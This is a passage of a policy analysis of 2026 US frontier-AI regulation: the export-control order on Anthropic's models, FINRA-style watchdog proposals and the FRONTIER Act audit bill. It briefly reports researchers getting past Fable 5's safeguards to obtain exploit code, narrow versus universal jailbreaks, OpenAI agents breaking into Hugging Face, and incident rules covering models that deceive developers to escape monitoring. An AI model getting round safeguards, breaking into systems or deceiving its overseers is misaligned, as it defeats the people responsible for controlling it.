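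Finally, officials must decide what to publish. Developers can train on test questions that become public, and publishing some results would help attackers. But the government can keep the questions secret and still publish scores, as CAISI does with PortBench. Public results let customers compare products, outside researchers look for mistakes, and voters see whether officials knew about a danger and did nothing.

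Congress can have safety findings published even when an administration prefers secrecy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates on behalf of Congress, so the White House cannot order it to stop publishing. On November 18, 2026, the GAO reported that four leading American chatbots had given its investigators viable attack plans, two of them for mass-casualty bombings, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). The GAO cannot make a developer change anything, and these models were already available to the public. But Senator Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who requested the report, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress. She has promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release.

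## The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order creating the voluntary 30-day review, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models that were already on sale. It used existing export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of that law against a particular frontier model. Within hours of the restriction, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer worldwide.

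### From launch to restoration

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. The government had seen the model before its release and worked with Anthropic to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

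Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. A willful violation of export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

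Two weeks of daily talks followed, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 26, Lutnick sent another letter allowing a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a license. The permission also covered the foreign employees of Anthropic and these partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had found the safeguards for the partners appropriate. Fable 5, the model the public had been using, remained restricted until the department lifted all the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to selected organizations, and Anthropic continued to consult the government about adding more.

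### The disputed security concern

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his first letter. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to the administration.

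Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. At a House hearing in July, he would not confirm or deny Jassy's role. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global (2026)). He added that the department's AI testing center was responsible for such assessments. This seems to conflict with Transformer's report that the center's results had little effect on the decision.

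Another possible reason is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). This account comes from a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

Anthropic disputed how serious the Amazon finding was. In its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight of the other models it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Hoefer reports that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work regarded it as defensive research rather than a jailbreak.

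Anthropic also objected to the standard. The company distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which gets a model to do one specific thing it should refuse, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic doubts any developer can prevent all narrow jailbreaks, so it argued that recalling models over them would essentially halt all new releases.

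Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The export-control order therefore helped officials obtain much of the cooperation that is only voluntary under the 30-day review.

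### Treating access as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. An export usually means sending something abroad, but the regulations also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Foreign persons include most people on work or student visas, but not American citizens or permanent residents.

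BIS normally publishes lists of the items it controls, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain transactions now require a license. According to HSF Kramer, BIS sent such letters to Nvidia about exporting some of its products to China. Kessler says these letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review license applications, so BIS can act very quickly.

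Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, and the other is a section of the 2018 act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulation is an awkward basis for a worldwide restriction, because it concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries, while Lutnick's order applied equally to a Canadian programmer.

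It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer types a request and receives an answer, while the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said using cloud software remotely was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. Mayer Brown also mentions the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill suggests that some members of Congress think BIS lacks it.

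The department's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, questions this argument. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, much as a competitor can learn from a model's answers.

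The essay also considers the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.

### What review a company can seek

A company that receives an "is informed" letter can apply for a license, and the regulations allow up to 90 days for a decision. It can also appeal within the Commerce Department to the head of BIS, but the restriction stays in force during the appeal unless officials agree to suspend it. Neither route offers a quick decision from anyone outside the executive branch.

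Going to court is difficult too. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or that skipped required procedures. Congress exempted export-control decisions from that review. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but judges apply a demanding standard to such claims. FedEx argued that the department had exceeded its powers by holding delivery companies liable for illegal exports in their customers' packages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

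Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. An agency can avoid an unfavorable ruling this way and still threaten to send another letter.

Members of Congress cannot suspend an order on their own, but two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned this one in a June 18 letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether he had followed the act's interagency and public-notice process for identifying emerging technologies.

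### Why Americans lost access, and what the law cannot reach

Lutnick's order let Americans keep using both models. Anthropic cut off Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Checking the people who log in directly would not have been enough. The National Law Review explains that many businesses build Anthropic's models into their own software, which can automatically pass along requests from foreign employees and contractors. Reddie says a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

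The order therefore halted service entirely only because Anthropic lacked verified records of its customers' citizenship. A developer with those records could have blocked foreigners and continued to serve everyone else, including American criminals.

Export controls also do little about accidents inside a laboratory. An American engineer who tests a model on American servers is not exporting anything. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a letter to OpenAI could have kept foreign staff away from the research prototype, but it could not have stopped American staff from running the same tests. Excluding foreign staff might make a laboratory less safe if some of them are its best security engineers.

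Open-weight models are another gap. The regulations generally exempt published software, and nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded. The law also doesn't give BIS a general power to make developers test their models or report incidents, although BIS can attach conditions to a license.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

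On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, including Sol, its most capable version, to about 20 companies that the government had approved (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). The broader release followed within weeks. Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook wrote in July that OpenAI had made "significant changes" at the government's request before releasing Sol. The change OpenAI described publicly was the limited first release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also described stronger safeguards but did not attribute them to the government. It objected to this kind of access process becoming "the long-term default."

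Officials did not publicly invoke any legal power over OpenAI, and the company described its cooperation as voluntary. It had started working with the administration before the order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar letter cannot fully explain its cooperation. But a company that had just watched its main competitor switch off two models would take such a request very seriously. In July, Kessler told lawmakers that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

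The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary review has become an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress sees a "stark contradiction" with the June 2 executive order. There is no legal contradiction, because the executive order's bar on mandatory licensing covers only its own review provisions and does not affect export-control law. The practical difference may still be small for a developer planning a release.

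### Speed and "presidential regulation"

Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman criticized this style of government in *Presidential Regulation* (2025). The two legal scholars argue that presidents of both parties increasingly regulate the economy themselves, using powers over national security, foreign affairs and emergencies. Their examples include Biden's rules for AI developers. Using these powers, presidents can bypass a deadlocked Congress, avoid the procedures that slow agencies down and expect judges to defer to them. Meyer and Sitaraman consider the results less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

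*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies the term to the Anthropic order and the request to OpenAI. The term fits only loosely, because Meyer and Sitaraman distinguish a president's own powers from those of agencies, and Lutnick used powers that belong to the Commerce Department. Their three criticisms apply much better. The public could not read Lutnick's letter until Bloomberg published it on June 16. Anthropic had no way to get a prompt independent review. And the department abandoned a worldwide restriction in less than three weeks, part of what Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls a volatile approach.

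The main defense of the order is that no other tool was fast enough. Writing a regulation with public comment usually takes months, and passing a statute can take years. Hoefer acknowledges that policy on a new technology often starts with individual enforcement decisions because events move faster than rulemaking. Mayer Brown says the department used the tools it had against what the government saw as a significant threat and can still write more tailored controls. If the Amazon technique had given every Fable 5 user the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, waiting months to act would have been reckless.

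This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but it does not justify the way the department used this one. Officials could have given Anthropic their evidence in writing and still acted just as quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish technical thresholds in a category of the export rules meant for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know what concerned the government. Kessler, though, told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

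Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statute with a fair and transparent process. Such a process can be fast. For example, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side, but the order generally expires after 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it.

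## An industry-funded watchdog under the Securities and Exchange Commission

The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI persuaded some officials and developers that the government needed a more predictable way to check new models. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body funded mostly by the industry. Three days later, Eastland and Cook reported that the administration was considering its own plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Both plans borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Neither plan had taken effect by early December.

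### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA is a nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses their employees, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It oversees roughly 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers, and spends over $1 billion a year, most of it from fees.

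FINRA's power over securities firms comes from Congress. Federal securities law requires almost any firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels therefore has to leave most of the securities business.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began in 1939 with voluntary membership. But the law let members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers in 1983.

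FINRA files proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and usually has to approve them before they take effect. The process can take up to 240 days if the SEC has doubts. The SEC can also amend or repeal FINRA's existing rules. FINRA's examiners inspect firms regularly and can demand documents and testimony without first suspecting a violation, which FBI agents cannot do at an AI laboratory. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

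If the examiners find a violation, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring charges before a hearing panel, which usually includes two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. Many cases settle first. In 2021, for example, the trading app Robinhood agreed to a $57 million fine in a settlement.

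### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis calls for a "Standards Body" overseen by the federal government, but does not say which agency would oversee it. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He later told Axios that independent members should hold a majority and that he hoped the body would start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

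The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class," whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt. Unlike a computing threshold, this definition would cover a highly capable model that took little computing power to train, but a developer might not know whether its model qualifies until after training it.

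The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test models for hacking ability, biological threats and other serious dangers. It would also test agents for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own and keep them private. It would update the tests perhaps every three months.

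At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in the existing federal review. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust," a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis thinks this requirement could follow quickly, but he sets no date and does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, by contrast, wants a federal agency that has the power to block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

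A passing result would be hard to define. A test can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but someone has to decide what success rate is too high for a public release. The answer depends on how useful the model is, how well its safeguards work and how much risk the public should accept. Computer scientists can inform that decision but have no special authority to make it.

FINRA's experience is of limited help here because it mainly regulates how firms behave and, as Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* points out, rarely vets financial products before they go on sale. Its inspections are a better precedent for the practices that Hassabis would encourage but not require, such as vetting key staff and securing a laboratory's internal systems. Inspectors could also examine models that a developer uses only in-house.

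### The Bessent plan and its fate

The administration's plan would have created an independent regulator, reporting to the SEC, to vet the safety of AI models. Eastland and Cook wrote that it would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Hassabis had not proposed a role for banks, but Bessent worried that AI-assisted attacks could damage the banking system. It was unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and how the SEC would supervise it. Eastland and Cook gave no review period or schedule for making the tests compulsory; the 30-day period comes from Hassabis's proposal.

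For a few weeks, a new regulator seemed likely. On July 23, three policy experts, including former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy), which gave advice on how to build one. In mid-August, officials presented a FINRA-style framework to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration also drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

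Mark Zuckerberg then discussed the idea with Trump by phone in the week of August 17. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed it, Mint reports, but another person briefed on the call said he only asked that the regulator's appointees share Trump's light-touch approach. Hassabis's review could take about a month, and Zuckerberg argued in an August essay that delaying a model by even a month would endanger America's lead over China.

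By August 28, work on the order had reportedly stalled (Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*). Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, described the remaining choices in early September as a FINRA-style body and a voluntary scheme like Hollywood's film ratings. No federal law requires studios to submit films for rating, but many cinemas will not show unrated films. An AI rating could have a similar effect if large customers and insurers required it, though developers could still offer unrated models to everyone else.

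Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk also objected, although Musk had praised Hassabis's recommendations in July. Trump ultimately did not agree to create the body, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of companies "begging the government to regulate them" and compared their requests to a Trojan horse. Bessent told Congress in mid-September that legal liability was the best safeguard and warned against regulatory capture by large laboratories (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

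Two weeks later, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn away from the government scrutiny Trump ordered in June. The accord does not create a permanent body to write standards or run tests.

### What industry money could buy

The best argument for industry funding is the size of the technical job. The Associated Press reported a figure of $10 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing center, and FINRA spends more than 100 times that. A private body could also pay salaries above federal limits and buy the computing power it needs for large tests.

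Compulsory fees would give the watchdog a steadier income than an annual budget from Congress. They would also prevent a developer from withholding payment after a bad result or hiring a more lenient examiner, both risks when developers choose and pay their own evaluators. Having its own income might make it easier for the watchdog to keep publishing its findings if the White House objected, depending on how much control the supervising agency had.

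Predictability matters most to developers. Hassabis called the June restrictions on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call," according to Axios. Published procedures, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal would let a company plan a release. But an ordinary government agency could offer all of these, so the need for predictability is an argument for clear rules rather than for self-regulation in particular.

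The body's speed is less certain. Its staff might write a new test in weeks, but under FINRA's procedure the SEC could then spend up to 240 days considering it. A test that needed updating every three months might be obsolete before the SEC approved it. Securities law has a quicker route, in which certain rules take effect when FINRA files them and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. Congress could allow this for individual test questions but require advance approval of the passing score, since that score determines which models can go on sale.

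### Who would control the examiner

FINRA's history supports some of the objections to self-regulation. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who had coordinated prices at their customers' expense. The SEC found that the dealers had too much influence over the predecessor, which then agreed to give outsiders more control. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately today, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. It expects a similar body for AI to be even weaker without a government agency behind it.

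Both public and industry-funded regulators can fail. The SEC, like FINRA and its predecessor, examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his enormous fraud.

Members could dominate an AI body more easily because there would be so few of them. If six developers shared the cost equally, each would provide about 17 percent of the budget, so a dispute with one of them could threaten the body's work. Industry representatives on the board might also learn about a competitor's unreleased model. Hindustan Times reports that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk worried that the body would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had commercial reasons to prefer lighter regulation, but the danger is real, especially if the leading developers help write tests that their rivals must pass.

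A majority of independent board members would help if those members had no ties to the developers. Many leading AI researchers have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one or rely on one for research funding. Congress could make board members sell their shares and bar them from working for a developer soon after they leave the board. Strict rules would leave fewer experts eligible, though, and expertise is the main reason for creating the body.

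*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role alongside public oversight. The point applies strongly to AI. FINRA enforces federal securities laws as well as its own rules, but an AI body would have no comparable set of federal safety laws to enforce, so it would have to decide for itself what counts as safe.

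The SEC would also be an odd supervisor for this work. Its lawyers, accountants and economists know how to judge a rule about brokers' fees, but not whether a biology test predicts a real danger. If the SEC could not evaluate the body's tests, it would probably approve whatever it received. The commission can require companies that sell shares to the public to disclose important risks to investors, but a developer could meet that requirement and still have a dangerous model. Congress could address the lack of expertise by choosing a supervisor with more technical staff, which would be compatible with Hassabis's proposal.

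### Government power in private hands

A private body that could keep a product off the American market would also face a constitutional challenge. The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress and executive power to the president, and courts do not let Congress hand either to a private group that the government does not control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law that let private boards propose coal prices, because a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

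FINRA depends on the same distinction. The most important recent challenge came from Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled, partly for charging customers unreasonable fees. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of continuing to break the rules and tried to expel it through a faster procedure. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was using government power unconstitutionally.

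In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine was likely to win on one point, that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had run out. An expulsion could destroy the business before the SEC could correct a mistake. The court allowed FINRA's hearing to continue and did not declare FINRA itself unconstitutional, although one judge would have gone further. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

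That year the Supreme Court also decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which concerned a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission run a fund for phone and internet subsidies. The court upheld the arrangement because the commission kept the final say. Together, these cases suggest that a private AI body could test models and recommend decisions, but a government agency would need to be able to overrule that body before it did serious and irreversible damage to a company.

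For tests before release, Congress could meet this requirement by having the agency make the final decision on the body's recommendation and keeping the model off the market until it does. Withdrawing a model already on sale is harder, because a dangerous model could remain in use while the agency decides. A statute could solve this by letting the agency itself issue a temporary stop order while it reviews the body's findings.

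Giving the government control of the board would create different legal problems. The more the government controls a supposedly private organization, the more likely a court is to treat it as part of the government. Its senior officials would then have to be appointed in the ways the Constitution allows and answer to the president. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down job protections for members of the board that regulates company auditors because the protections made them too independent of the president.

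### What Congress would have to enact

An executive order could invite developers to join a private body and tell agencies to work with it. The order could not make developers join, pay fees or obey the body's decisions, and neither could the SEC under its existing authority over securities. A binding system would need a statute that defined which developers it covered and prohibited them from deploying a frontier model without the required approval. The statute would also have to authorize fees, inspections and penalties, and let companies appeal to the supervising agency and then to a court.

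The SEC would need the power to change the watchdog's rules as well as approve them. In 2020, Congress created a private regulator, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC could not rewrite the authority's rules, and Congress amended the law within weeks to give the FTC that power. Racing groups then challenged the authority's enforcement powers, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to reconsider the dispute.

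Foreign and open models would need separate provisions. A Chinese developer with no American office could ignore the watchdog. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host an untested frontier model, but that would not stop people from running downloaded copies on their own machines.

Congress would probably also have to change antitrust law for the body to coordinate a slowdown, as Hassabis suggests. Competitors generally cannot legally agree to hold back their products, even for a good reason. Courts have protected some self-regulation in the securities industry from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises it closely, but AI developers have no such supervisor. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions between companies, according to FedScoop. That waiver might not cover an agreement to delay a model.

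## Audits supervised by the Commerce Department: the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, and the AEGIS draft, which Anthropic has circulated in Congress, would each make every large developer hire an outside evaluator and have the Commerce Department supervise the evaluators. The proposal for an industry-funded watchdog would instead put one private body in charge of testing frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop using a dangerous model, while the AEGIS draft would require the department to ask a federal judge for such an order. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

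### The June discussion draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, and Lori Trahan released the first version, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4, 2026. Members of Congress publish discussion drafts to collect comments before they introduce a bill.

The draft covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Each developer would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it decided whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protected the model from theft and how it responded to incidents. The framework would also have to cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model would get around oversight.

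Licensed auditors would check every six months whether the companies were following these plans, with full access to records, staff and systems. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing center would run the system and receive $300 million over three years, about ten times the annual budget that the Associated Press reported. The center would also license the auditors and receive developers' accident reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

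In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Both this restriction and the new federal duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The restriction on states drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake." *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led a House AI task force with Obernolte, and colleagues said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Two technology trade groups supported the draft. Opposition crossed party lines, with Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, calling preemption a "non-starter."

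The draft was also too broad to advance easily. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it covered research funding, school curriculums and workforce programs as well as frontier safety, and as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. The sponsors split it up, and the frontier-safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act.

### The bill as introduced

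Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as original sponsors. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July 22, replaces the single revenue test with three tiers. Developers in a higher tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

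| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | In the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
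| Very large frontier developer | In the past 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessments |

A company must pass both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research but had almost no revenue would stay in the bottom tier and not need a safety framework or an auditor. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

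The commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary of commerce for AI security to take charge. Within 180 days of enactment, this official would have to issue minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. Developers would still write the frameworks and choose the risk thresholds, but within limits set by the government. A developer that didn't follow its own framework would be breaking federal law.

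An auditor would check each large developer for this every year. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. The category covers the theft of a model's weights, catastrophic harm, and loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury to law enforcement within 24 hours.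 The bill doesn't define "loss of control," so which incidents count would depend heavily on how officials interpreted the term.

Each violation of these duties could bring a fine of up to $1 million per day. At that rate, a federal fine could reach Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation, $3 million, in three days. The US attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports.

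### What the licensed evaluators would judge

An audit that checks only whether a company followed its plan can miss flaws in the plan itself. The FRONTIER Act would therefore require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan and the company's precautions are good enough. These organizations would report at least every six months, and their work would cover internal use as well as public releases.

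They would apply the bill's standard, under which a developer has done enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This is more demanding than checking paperwork, but a model with a disastrous worst case could still pass. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $500 million a year, and a popular product could easily bring benefits worth more than that. The calculation also does not distinguish between the people who would benefit and those who would bear the risk. Nobody can estimate the probability of such a disaster with much confidence, so two competent evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

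Evaluators would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a company could not negotiate over a bad finding before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done, or intended to do, about the recommendations. The evaluator would then have seven days to say whether it considered this response adequate. If new information undermined an earlier report, the evaluator would have to file a supplement within seven days. The under secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

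However, the bill does not clearly require a developer to adopt the recommendations. Its penalties cover a company that fails to hire an evaluator, denies it access or doesn't respond, but they do not explicitly cover one that responds by declining the recommendations. The under secretary's regulations must address "circumstances mandating corrective action," which might fill this gap. But that phrase appears among the rules for licensing evaluators, so a developer could argue that it applies only to evaluators.

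The government would influence evaluators mainly through licensing. To get a license, an organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. The under secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Evaluators would therefore have a strong reason to put their concerns in writing, and they would have more to fear from missing a problem than the assessors who approved Facebook's privacy controls did.

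The bill protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except where willful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Injured people could therefore do little about a careless evaluator. Without some protection, few organizations might accept the work, since one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt them. But protection this broad makes the under secretary almost the only check on evaluators' quality.

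There may also be too few evaluators, since METR and similar groups are small and many experts have ties to the developers. The bill therefore would not require developers to hire an evaluator until one year after the department first licenses one with enough capacity. Officials would first have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so assessments might not begin until 18 months or more after enactment. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether there were enough independent evaluators.

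Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, says that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful, and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing" (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

### The commerce secretary's stop orders

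An evaluator who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could also act without a referral. The FRONTIER Act sets out this procedure:

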